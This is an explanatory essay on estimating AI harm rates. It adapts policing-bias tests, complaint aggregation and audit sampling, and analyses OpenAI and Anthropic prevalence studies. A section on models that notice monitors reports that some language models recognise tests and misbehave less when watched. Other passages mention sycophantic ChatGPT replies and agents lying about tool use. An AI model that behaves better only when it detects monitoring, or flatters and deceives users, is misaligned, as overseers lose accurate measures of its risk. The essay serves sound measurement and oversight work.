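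Stanford researchers have since applied the test to data from across the country. In Texas, about 25% of the drivers stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% just after dusk (Stanford University, *Stanford Open Policing Project analyzed data from nearly 100 million traffic stops*), which gives a K of about 1.33. Their national estimate uses only the weeks around the start and end of daylight saving time, when sunset shifts by an hour on the clock overnight but the season hardly changes. K was about 1.03 for state patrols and 1.04 for city police.

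The national dataset is so large that chance can't explain the results, but a small change in who is on the road could. If Black drivers made up 20.6% of the drivers at risk in daylight and 20% after dark, K would be about 1.04 without any profiling. But K usually understates profiling, so a value close to 1 doesn't mean the problem is small.

### Street lights and careful drivers

K would measure the full effect of seeing a driver's race only if officers could always see it in daylight and never after dark. Suppose officers are twice as likely to stop a Black driver when they can see the driver's race, and otherwise treat everyone alike. If they can see it 90% of the time in daylight and 10% of the time after dark, K is 1.9 ÷ 1.1, or 1.73. If street lights raise the after-dark figure to 60%, K falls to 1.9 ÷ 1.6, or 1.19.

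Darkness does seem to make a driver's race much harder to see. Grogger and Ridgeway cite a traffic survey whose observer could identify the race of only 6% of drivers around dusk. But the effect of darkness varies between cities, and officers may also guess a driver's race from the car. *How Dark is Dark?* (Horrace and Rohlin, 2016) added street-light locations to the test in Syracuse, New York, and the results moved towards finding profiling of Black drivers.

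Drivers may also behave differently when officers can see them. If Black drivers expect police to single them out, they may keep to the speed limit more carefully in daylight than after dark. Suppose they make up half of the drivers at risk after dark but only 40% in daylight. The ratio of Black to non-Black drivers at risk is then 1 after dark and 0.67 in daylight. If officers' likelihood of stopping Black drivers relative to others were 1.5 times as high in daylight as after dark, the two effects would cancel and K would be exactly 1.

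A change in driving can make profiling look like its opposite, while street lighting can only weaken the test. Grogger and Ridgeway calculated that the Black share of drivers at risk would have to rise from 50% on light evenings to 59% on dark ones for the Oakland data to become statistically convincing evidence of profiling. That rise is close to the one in the example.

Lighting can also affect which offences officers notice. They see a broken headlight mainly at night, so if such faults are more common on Black drivers' cars, K will be too low. Analysts can leave out these stops if the records include the reason for each stop.

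Some analysts run the threshold test separately on daylight and night-time stops to see whether the racial gap in thresholds narrows after dark. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that this produces two very different risk distributions for the same group, although sunset doesn't change how likely people are to carry contraband. Their model uses one distribution for both conditions and requires each group's threshold to be no higher after dark than in daylight. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the ordinary test but estimated the thresholds less accurately.

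The simulated data followed both rules, so they couldn't show whether real officers do. The rule about thresholds is doubtful. If officers stop white pedestrians at a 20% risk and Black pedestrians at 10%, hiding race should raise the threshold for Black pedestrians, which the model doesn't allow.

### Hiding the name from reviewers

An AI provider can recreate the effect of darkness by hiding from reviewers which system or customer a case came from. Suppose its monitor flags 1,000 conversations from a bank, one of its largest customers, and 1,000 from a small start-up. The provider randomly assigns each conversation either to a reviewer who sees the customer's name or to one who doesn't.

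| | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: conversations reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Bank: confirmed harmful | 100 | 150 |
| Start-up: conversations reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Start-up: confirmed harmful | 150 | 150 |

Among the confirmed cases, the ratio of start-up to bank is 1.5 when reviewers see the name and 1 when they don't, so K is 1.5. Random assignment makes the two sets of conversations alike on average, whereas the police analyst has to assume that the mix of drivers stays the same. The provider also knows how many conversations each reviewer saw, so it can tell from the counts that reviewers are lenient towards the bank, not harsh towards the start-up.

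A conversation can reveal who the customer is even when the name is hidden, for example by mentioning a mortgage, just as street lighting can reveal a driver's race after dark. The provider can check for this by asking reviewers to guess the customer. If they are usually right, hiding the name conceals little, so a K near 1 isn't reassuring.

Another option is to show reviewers the same case under different names. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) similarly compared traffic stops of the same driver by officers who perceived the driver's race differently. Officers were more likely to search or arrest the driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic rather than white. A provider could give one transcript to two reviewers, with the bank's name on one copy and the start-up's on the other. If the reviewer is an AI model, the provider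 can run it twice on the transcript, changing only the name.

Blinded review can remove favouritism, but not mistakes that reviewers make regardless of the name. If no reviewer recognises a dangerous drug dose, the confirmed counts will be too low in both columns.

### Switching on a new detector

A provider's ability to detect harm changes abruptly when it switches on a new detector, just as the evening light changes abruptly when the clocks change. Suppose reviewers confirm 200 harmful conversations in the last week before the switch and 500 in the first week after it, out of a million conversations each week. If the harm rate was the same in both weeks, the new detector catches 2.5 times as much harm as the old one.

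The provider can use this factor to interpret a longer trend. If confirmed cases rose from 200 a week in January to 600 a week in June while use stayed constant, the detector explains a 2.5-fold increase and more frequent harm explains the remaining 1.2-fold increase (2.5 × 1.2 = 3). Anthropic's published totals for child abuse material can't be separated this way.

The comparison fails if the provider releases a new model on the same day it switches detectors. It is safer to run the new detector on stored conversations from before the switch, because both detectors are then tested on the same conversations. Either way, the provider learns only how the two detectors compare. If the old one caught 10% of all harm, the new one catches 25%, but the provider can't tell from the comparison whether the 10% figure is correct.

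### When the model notices the monitor

Stored conversations also avoid a problem similar to drivers being more careful in daylight, because a new monitor can't affect behaviour that has already been recorded. Recent experiments have found that some language models can recognise when somebody is testing them, and that they misbehave less when they do. If a new monitor comes with changes that an agent can detect, such as a warning in the agent's instructions, the agent's behaviour may change on the same day as the monitor.

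In this invented example, a much better monitor produces exactly the same log:

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful runs | 400 | 125 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 25% | 80% |
| Harmful runs in the log | 100 | 100 |

The provider might miss that the new monitor is better and that the agent now causes less harm where it sees signs of monitoring. The old behaviour could return wherever the agent sees no such signs, so the provider can't assume that harm has fallen everywhere.

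The same problem affects comparisons between safety tests and real use. If an agent causes harm in 1 of 1,000 test runs and 4 of 1,000 customer runs, the customers' tasks may be riskier, or the agent may have recognised the tests. The provider can keep the monitor from affecting the agent's behaviour by running it on copies of the logs after each run and leaving the agent's instructions and tools unchanged. This won't help if the task itself looks artificial, as many test tasks do.

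### Comparing officers with their colleagues

Internal benchmarking compares officers who work in similar conditions. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) applied it to 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York City in 2006. The analysis flagged 15 of nearly 3,000 officers because their stops involved a substantially larger share of Black and Hispanic people than the benchmark predicted.

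Officers work different shifts in different neighbourhoods, so a simple average of all other officers would be a poor benchmark. The method instead gives more weight to colleagues' stops that resemble the officer's own. In a hypothetical case, 84 of an officer's 100 stops are of Black or Hispanic people.

| | Officer's stops | Colleagues' stops | Weight of each colleague's stop | Black or Hispanic share of colleagues' stops |
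|---|---|---|---|---|
| North precinct, night | 80 | 200 | 0.4 | 90% |
| South precinct, day | 20 | 800 | 0.025 | 50% |

Without weights, the colleagues' share is 58%, and the officer's 84% looks extreme. With them, the colleagues' share is 82%, and the officer looks ordinary. The weight for each type of stop comes from

weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the probability that a stop of that type was made by this officer and not a colleague. For night stops in the north, p is 80 ÷ 280, which gives a weight of 0.4. Real stops differ in many more ways, so the analyst estimates p with a statistical model. A regression then adjusts for any remaining differences. The method is "doubly robust" because the comparison is sound if either the weights or the regression is right.

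With thousands of officers, some will look unusual by chance. Testing 3,000 officers at the 5% level would flag about 150 even if none differed from their colleagues. Ridgeway and MacDonald instead used the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged officers who are false alarms.

### Five thousand deployments of one model

A provider can use the same method to compare its customers' deployments of one model. It would compare each deployment with conversations from the others on similar subjects, in the same language and with similar tools. Without this adjustment, a mental health service would look worse than a coding assistant simply because more of its users are in distress.

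If all 5,000 deployments are harmless and the provider tests each at the 5% level, it will get about 250 false alarms. The next table assumes that 50 of the 5,000 have a higher harm rate than their peers, and that all 50 give equally strong signals.

| Rule for flagging | Harmful deployments found | False alarms | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each deployment | 49 | 248 | 84% |
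| 10% false discovery rate | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 15 | Almost none | Almost none |

A common way to control the false discovery rate starts by sorting the deployments by p-value, from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability that a deployment no worse than its peers would look at least as bad as this one. The provider finds the last deployment whose p-value is no larger than its rank ÷ 5,000 × 10%, then flags it and every deployment before it. Here that is the 40th, with a p-value of about 0.0008.

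The middle rule is sensible if a flag leads to a closer look, since investigators can dismiss four false alarms. A provider that cuts off customers without further checks would need a stricter rule.

To avoid included-variable bias, the weights should leave out anything that itself causes harm, such as a customer's instruction that the model never suggest professional help.

Small deployments are hard to assess. If the usual harm rate is 2 per 10,000 conversations, the expected number of harmful conversations in a deployment with 1,000 is 0.2. Its p-value would fall below 0.0008 only if it had at least four, which is 20 times the expected number. The method therefore finds large deployments with moderate problems more easily than small ones with serious problems. A customer may also look safe if its conversations are in a language the monitor handles poorly.

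Internal benchmarking can't detect a fault that all the peers share. If every officer in New York had singled out Black pedestrians to the same degree, none would have stood out, so the fact that only 15 were flagged doesn't show that the other 99.5% were unbiased. The problem is worse for AI deployments because they run the same model. If an update raises the harm rate from 2 to 20 per 10,000 everywhere, every deployment still matches its benchmark. To detect the increase, the provider would have to compare the new version with the old one.

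### Turning complaints into evidence

Complaints from users can reveal problems that the monitor wasn't designed to find. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent system for collecting them. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports as they arrived, and certain patterns would lead to action.

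The administrator could be the provider, a customer or an outside body. In one hypothetical example, a hospital collects reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments. It finds repeated errors in the write-ups of visits about pregnancy complications, so it tells the software company and gives maternity staff temporary rules for using the product. An incident database built from news stories would be unlikely to reveal this pattern, because it collects separate events involving many systems.

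An informal version of this worked in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute the quick response partly to luck, since the failures affected all kinds of users and made popular posts. Reddit accounts of ChatGPT apparently feeding people's spiritual delusions led to no comparable action at the time. Dai and colleagues suggest this was because Reddit presents such accounts as individual stories, but acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix.

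Collecting complaints doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond, but doesn't analyse the complaints itself. The agencies that run VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, do look for effects that are reported unusually often.

Dai and colleagues recognise several weaknesses in their proposal. People may not bother to report, or may send false reports to manipulate the result. A provider that runs the system can ignore its findings, while an outside group may run out of money. As of mid-2025, they knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

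### A test that runs as reports arrive

A companion paper provides a statistical test. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether any group sends more reports than its share of users would predict:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm rate × relative reporting

The relative harm rate is the group's harm rate divided by the average for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event, divided by the same measure for all users. It is affected by mistaken reports as well as by differences in how often people report real harm.

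The administrator has to assume an upper limit, b, on relative reporting. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

relative harm rate ≥ β ÷ b

For example, if a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm, its harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average. The reports can't show whether 1.25 is a safe upper limit. If the group could be as much as 1.75 times as likely to report a harm, the reports don't show that it suffers more harm than average.

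Reports arrive over months, and the administrator will want to check them continually. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every new report, will almost certainly give a false alarm eventually. One solution in the paper treats the test as a series of bets.

Suppose Spanish speakers are 10% of users, and the administrator wants to know whether they send more than 20% of reports (β = 2). The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next report will come from a Spanish speaker. At a fixed stake, the money might grow by 40% after each report from a Spanish speaker and shrink by 10% after every other report. If exactly 20% of reports come from Spanish speakers, the bet is fair:

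0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

The chance that a series of fair bets ever turns $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the betting continues. An administrator who tests 29 groups and sounds an alarm when any group's bet reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If half the reports come from Spanish speakers, the money passes $290 after about 50 reports. The real method adjusts the stake as it goes along.

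This guarantee covers only a group's share of reports. Whether a high share means more harm still depends on b. The calculation also assumes that reports arrive independently, so an organised campaign could set off an alarm.

### Vaccine and mortgage reports

Dai and colleagues tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were most at risk. A faster version, whose guarantee is only approximate, would have flagged them after 34 reports, on 22 February.

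This suggests that the test could have identified the affected group early, but it doesn't show that the test could have discovered the side effect, because Dai and colleagues chose myocarditis in hindsight. They suggest that an administrator at the time might have picked it because doctors had already published individual cases. They also had to estimate how many vaccinated people were in each group by multiplying the separate figures for age and sex.

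The second example used records of mortgage applications to three large US lenders in 2019. Harm meant refusing a loan to an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Dai and colleagues simulated the reports so that they could vary who complained and compare the alarms with the true refusal rates. The table gives average results for the betting test.

| Who is most likely to report | Highest relative reporting in any group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 |
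|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 16,425 |
| All refused applicants equally | 2.3 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 4,629 |

The alarm came soonest when the reports were least informative, because people with poor finances sent many reports that didn't involve the harm in question. Even so, across these six cases, the first group the betting test flagged had an average harm rate between 1.65 and 1.98 times that of all applicants. But with β at 1.8 and relative reporting as high as 2.7, the formula guarantees only that the group's harm rate is at least 0.67 times the average.

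When people with poor finances reported most and β was 1.6, the first group the faster test flagged had a harm rate only 1.05 times the average. Requiring a larger excess of reports gives some protection against unequal reporting, but it can take more reports to reach, and the last column shows how many more.

### Complaints about a new model version

The test would have missed the ChatGPT problem if the groups had been defined by age or language, because an update that affects everyone equally can produce many complaints without changing any group's share of them. A provider could solve this by treating each model version as a group.

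Suppose a provider gives a new version to a random 10% of users, and half of all complaints concern that version. The new version then receives nine times as many complaints per user as the old one. Because the provider assigned versions at random, it doesn't have to worry that the new version's users are more inclined to complain. But users might still report a larger share of the new version's failures if those failures are easier to notice. An assistant that praises absurd ideas will attract more complaints than one that gives slightly wrong drug doses, even if the second does more harm.

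## Random samples of all traffic

In a random audit, the provider draws conversations by chance from all its traffic, and reviewers judge whether each one is harmful. The sample can therefore include harmful conversations that no user reported and no monitor flagged. If every conversation has the same chance of selection and the reviewers judge correctly, the share of harmful conversations in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, however poor the monitor is.

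### Why police rarely have a random sample

The police equivalent would be to search randomly chosen drivers, which US law mostly forbids. An officer generally needs the driver's consent or good reason to expect evidence of a crime before searching a car. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police can't stop individual drivers at random just to check their licences. The Court has allowed checkpoints for some purposes, such as catching drunk drivers. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down a city's drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

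The Indianapolis checkpoints came close to a random audit. Officers stopped a set number of cars, regardless of who was driving, and walked a drug-sniffing dog around each one. In 1998 they stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 55 drug arrests, or 4.7%. Officers still needed grounds or consent to search inside, so they may have missed some drugs. But Maryland police had much higher hit rates in the same decade, about a third for both Black and white drivers, because they chose whom to search.

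An AI provider can review logged conversations without stopping anyone, but the review intrudes on users' privacy. Providers reduce this intrusion by having language models read the conversations and giving staff only totals and summaries. Privacy rules can still limit the sample. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

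Deletion also limits what random samples can show. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It could sample ordinary traffic for one week, but Anthropic doesn't keep that traffic long enough to show a trend over a year. For the trend, the paper had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer but which aren't a random sample.

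### A hundred thousand conversations each

Suppose the providers of assistants A and B each review 100,000 random conversations, and the reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations expected in the sample | 20 | 32 |
| Estimated total | 2,000 | 640 |
| Standard error of the total | 450 | 110 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so A's count of 20 has a standard error of about 4.5 and could easily have been 15 or 25. Each conversation in A's sample represents 100 in its traffic, so the standard error of the estimate for all of A's traffic is about 450 cases.

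The audit estimates both totals without bias, but it can't reliably show that B is worse. The expected difference between the samples is 12 cases, with a standard error of √(20 + 32), or 7.2. The difference is therefore 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. An audit of this size would detect the difference only about 38% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the providers would have to review about 285,000 conversations each.

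### Combining the flags with a random sample

Most of those reviews would be of conversations that nobody suspects, while the monitor has already gathered more than half of the harm in a small pile. Stratified sampling takes advantage of this. The provider divides its traffic into groups, called strata, samples each at a different rate, and adds up the results:

estimated total = sum over the strata of N × (x ÷ n)

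N is the number of conversations in a stratum, n is the number reviewed, and x is the number of those that are harmful. If A's provider reviews all 4,000 flagged conversations and 100,000 of the 9,996,000 unflagged ones, it should get

4,000 × (1,200 ÷ 4,000) + 9,996,000 × (8 ÷ 100,000) = 1,200 + 800 = 2,000

Each harmful conversation therefore counts N ÷ n times, which is once if the monitor flagged it and about 100 times if it didn't. Without these weights, the provider would count 1,208 harmful conversations among 104,000 and estimate a harm rate 58 times too high.

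Reviewers read all of the flagged part, so the only uncertainty comes from the 8 unflagged cases, and the standard error falls from about 450 to about 280 (√8 × 100). The same design gives B an estimate of 640 with a standard error of about 55. The harm rates are 2.0 and 3.2 per 10,000, each with a standard error of about 0.28, and the difference between them is three times its own standard error. Without the review of a few thousand flags, the random samples would have had to be more than three times as large to improve the comparison as much.

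The provider can also use the unflagged sample to calculate the monitor's catch rate, 1,200 ÷ 2,000 or 60%, and to see what kind of harm the monitor misses. In the earlier example of a monitor retrained on its own flags, A's monitor initially missed 700 conversations in which harm built up gradually and 100 with explicit signs of danger. The 8 unflagged cases would typically be 7 gradual and 1 explicit, which should be enough to warn the provider before it retrains the monitor.

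If the monitor gives scores, the provider can use them to add strata. Suppose 600 of A's 800 missed cases are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the cut-off. Reviewing 20,000 of these and 80,000 of the lower-scoring conversations would cut the standard error to about 165. But reviewers would expect to find only one or two harmful conversations in the lower-scoring group, and each would count 124 times in the estimate. About one audit in five would find none there, and the provider would then estimate a total of about 1,800 and greatly understate the uncertainty.

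Sheahan looked for misbehaviour in conversations where the user's mood got worse, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is a sensible way to discover unfamiliar problems, but the share of violations found there isn't a rate for all traffic. The signal is also too weak to make a random audit much more precise. By comparison, A's flagged conversations are nearly 4,000 times as likely to be harmful as its unflagged ones.

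### When a sample finds nothing

A clean sample doesn't prove that the harm rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no harmful conversations among n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper limit of about

3 ÷ n

If a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 harmful conversations in 10 million. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in a million takes a sample of 3 million conversations with no harmful ones.

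IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal runs of its own coding agents over five months, and that no real run triggered the highest severity level. Even if there were only 10 million runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million on the rate of such alerts.

The limit on severe misbehaviour is higher, because the monitor may miss some of it:

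upper limit = 3 ÷ (n × share of severe cases that the monitor catches)

If the monitor catches 10% of severe cases, the limit rises to 3 in a million. If it can't recognise some kind of sabotage at all, millions of clean runs provide no evidence about it.

The provider can estimate the catch rate by sampling the runs that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, including probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work and an agent that investigates. It also lists audits of current internal traffic among the checks on this system. If each layer passes on only the runs it flags, an audit has to include runs that the first layer did not flag, because those runs never reach the later layers.

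### When the judge makes mistakes

Paying people to read 100,000 conversations is expensive, so providers usually have a language model judge them. If harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the judge marks every harmful conversation as harmful, but also 0.1% of harmless ones. In A's sample it would mark the 20 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so A's harm rate would look six times as high as it is. B would have 132 marked conversations, so its rate would appear to be only 1.1 times A's instead of 1.6 times.

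If the provider knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the estimate:

harm rate = (marked share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of harmful conversations that the judge marks, and f is the share of harmless ones it marks. For A, the marked share is 0.12%, s is 100% and f is 0.1%, which gives the correct rate of 2 per 10,000.

But the provider has to estimate f. If it tests the judge on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless, it should expect about 10 mistakes but could easily get 4 or 16. The table shows how A's result changes with the estimate of f.

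| Estimate of f | Corrected harm rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 8 |
| 0.08% | 4 |
| 0.10% | 2 |
| 0.12% | 0 |
| 0.16% | −4 |

The correction is unstable because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. If the harm were common, occurring in 10% of conversations, the same range of errors would move the corrected rate only between 9.9% and 10.1%.

When a harm is rare, it is better to have people check every conversation that the judge marks. For A, they would check only about 120 conversations, and this would remove most of the false alarms. If they wrongly confirm 5 of the 100 harmless conversations the judge marked, the estimate is 25% too high, compared with 500% without the check.

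Missed cases distort the estimate proportionally less. A judge that catches 80% of harmful conversations would find 16 of A's 20, and dividing 16 by 0.8 would recover the 20. But the provider will probably measure the 80% on harmful conversations it already knows about, which are mostly ones its monitor flagged. If those are easier to recognise than the rest, the judge's true catch rate is below 80% and the corrected estimate is still too small.

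A judge's performance on a test set can also mislead about how it will do on real traffic. If half of the test conversations are harmful, a judge that catches 99% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the others will be right in 99% of the cases it marks. On A's traffic, the same judge would be right in 2% of the cases it marks. Sheahan tested OpenAI's judges on a set that contained more misbehaviour than normal traffic. On that set, newer models were better judges than older ones, but the results can't be used as error rates for a random audit.

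### A correction on real conversations

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show how much label error can matter in practice. They measured how often people mistreat chatbots, for example by insulting them, threatening them or trying to coerce them into breaking their rules. They studied about 1.5 million English user messages from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare models. They used two detectors, a list of hostile phrases and the harassment labels from OpenAI's moderation filter. A language model then judged a sample of the flagged messages, and one of the researchers rechecked some of its judgments.

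| Detector that flagged the message | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation filter only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The filter flagged 3.0% of all messages, but genuine cases were an estimated 0.9% of the total. Many of its mistakes were requests for the model to write something toxic, which isn't hostility towards the model.

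This corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. Zeng and colleagues also examined 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, using a broader definition of mistreatment, and found 4 missed cases. The 95% range for the missed share is 5.5% to 30.6%. Even at 5.5%, the missed cases would outnumber all the messages either detector flagged in any category. The sample is too small to establish the true rate, but it shows why an audit should review mostly unflagged traffic.

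### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT

The best-known prevalence figures from an AI provider are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

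ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. The two figures in the first row use different definitions: the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change substantially. It doesn't explain how it sampled the traffic or how often its classifiers are wrong. A footnote compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The problem can be worse when counting users than when counting messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week.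 If every user sent that many, false alarms alone would account for two thirds of the 0.15%.

These figures also measure users' distress, not harm by ChatGPT. To estimate harm, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced the rate of undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. OpenAI does publish other percentages, which Mengesha and colleagues used for their trend in harm, but it cautions that these don't represent average traffic.

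Experts don't always agree on what counts as a bad response. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed 71 to 77% of the time. That much disagreement could hide the difference between A and B, so a provider needs to publish its definition of harm along with the rate.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined a random sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case of "reality distortion potential", for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion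 that the government is plotting against them.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from none to severe.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
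| Signs that reality distortion occurred | 0.048% (0.045–0.052%) |
| Signs that the user acted against their values | 0.018% (0.016–0.021%) |

With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on these rates. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling error is roughly 6% in either direction. Mistakes by the models could matter much more. When Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with human reviewers, over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of the human rating, but a judge could meet this standard while often rating moderate cases as severe. If Opus wrongly rated 3 in 10,000 of the non-severe conversations as severe, about 450 of the 1,140 would be false positives.

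The initial screen, by contrast, makes the estimate too low, because it dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential or user vulnerability. If it dropped severe cases at the same rate, the 0.076% should be about 0.084%.

Sharma and colleagues consider the last two rows of the table likely underestimates, since people may act on bad advice and never return to tell Claude about it. But false alarms could also make these rows too high, so neither is a guaranteed minimum. They found no sign that anyone had adopted value judgments that weren't their own. Finding no cases in a sample of this size puts the upper limit at 2 in a million, but only for signs that appear in the transcript, so the researchers are right not to treat the zero as evidence that this doesn't happen. They describe their results as a broad picture without high precision, which seems fair.

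About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which make up around 40% of the traffic. A provider could therefore get a more precise rate from the same number of reviews by sampling more of the personal conversations and weighting the results.

Disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a change in who gave ratings. A provider could avoid this problem by judging a random sample of all conversations each month before deleting them, and keeping only the totals. It would still have to account for any change of judge, as it would for a new detector.

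### Estimating rates before a model's release

OpenAI also uses past traffic to predict how a new model will behave. Its method, deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then looks for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

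After each release, OpenAI could compare its predictions with real traffic. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so OpenAI might have predicted 15 or 6.7 for a true rate of 10 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered the predictions in advance, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the real traffic. But if the same grader judges both the simulated and the real replies, its mistakes will affect both rates, and the two can agree even if both are wrong.

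OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In its example, a sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million.

To test agents, OpenAI took 120,000 runs by GPT-5.4 on its employees' coding tasks and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Another model simulated the tools so that the replays couldn't damage a live system. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The test is valuable because it uses real work, but employees of an AI company may give agents different tasks and permissions than customers do. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside monitoring of its internal agents.

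### What social media platforms count

Social media platforms published prevalence estimates years before AI providers did. Facebook estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 video views in the fourth quarter of that year were of videos that broke its rules, more than 70% below the rate three years earlier. Both companies have reviewers judge a random sample of views. Facebook samples more heavily where it expects violations, and for very rare kinds of content it publishes only an upper limit.

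These platforms sample views instead of posts, so a post that a million people see counts a million times, and one that the platform removes before anyone sees it doesn't count. The rate therefore measures what reaches people after moderation. AI providers face a similar choice when a filter blocks some of a model's replies. They can sample everything the model writes to test the model, or only what users receive to measure the risk to users. If the filter blocks 90% of harmful replies, the two rates will differ by a factor of about ten.

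### Harm the sample can't contain

A random sample represents only the traffic from which the provider draws it. Suppose A's provider can review 80% of its conversations, because the other 20% come from people who opted out or from business customers whose contracts require immediate deletion. If the harm rate is 1.5 per 10,000 in the traffic it can review and 4 per 10,000 in the rest, the true rate is

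0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.0 per 10,000

The audit would report 1.5, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The provider could collect basic facts about the missing traffic, such as its volume, country and product, and give more weight to sampled conversations that resemble it. This works only if similar conversations are equally risky whether or not the provider can read them, but someone planning a fraud has an obvious reason to opt out. Developers have no logs to sample for models that people download and run on their own computers.

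A complete log of conversations can also lack the information that reviewers need. The AI-written note that wrongly mentioned illegal drugs in the Australian patient's medical record might have looked plausible. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to hear the appointment or ask the patient. Other harms appear only later, when a user follows bad advice or installs code with a security flaw.

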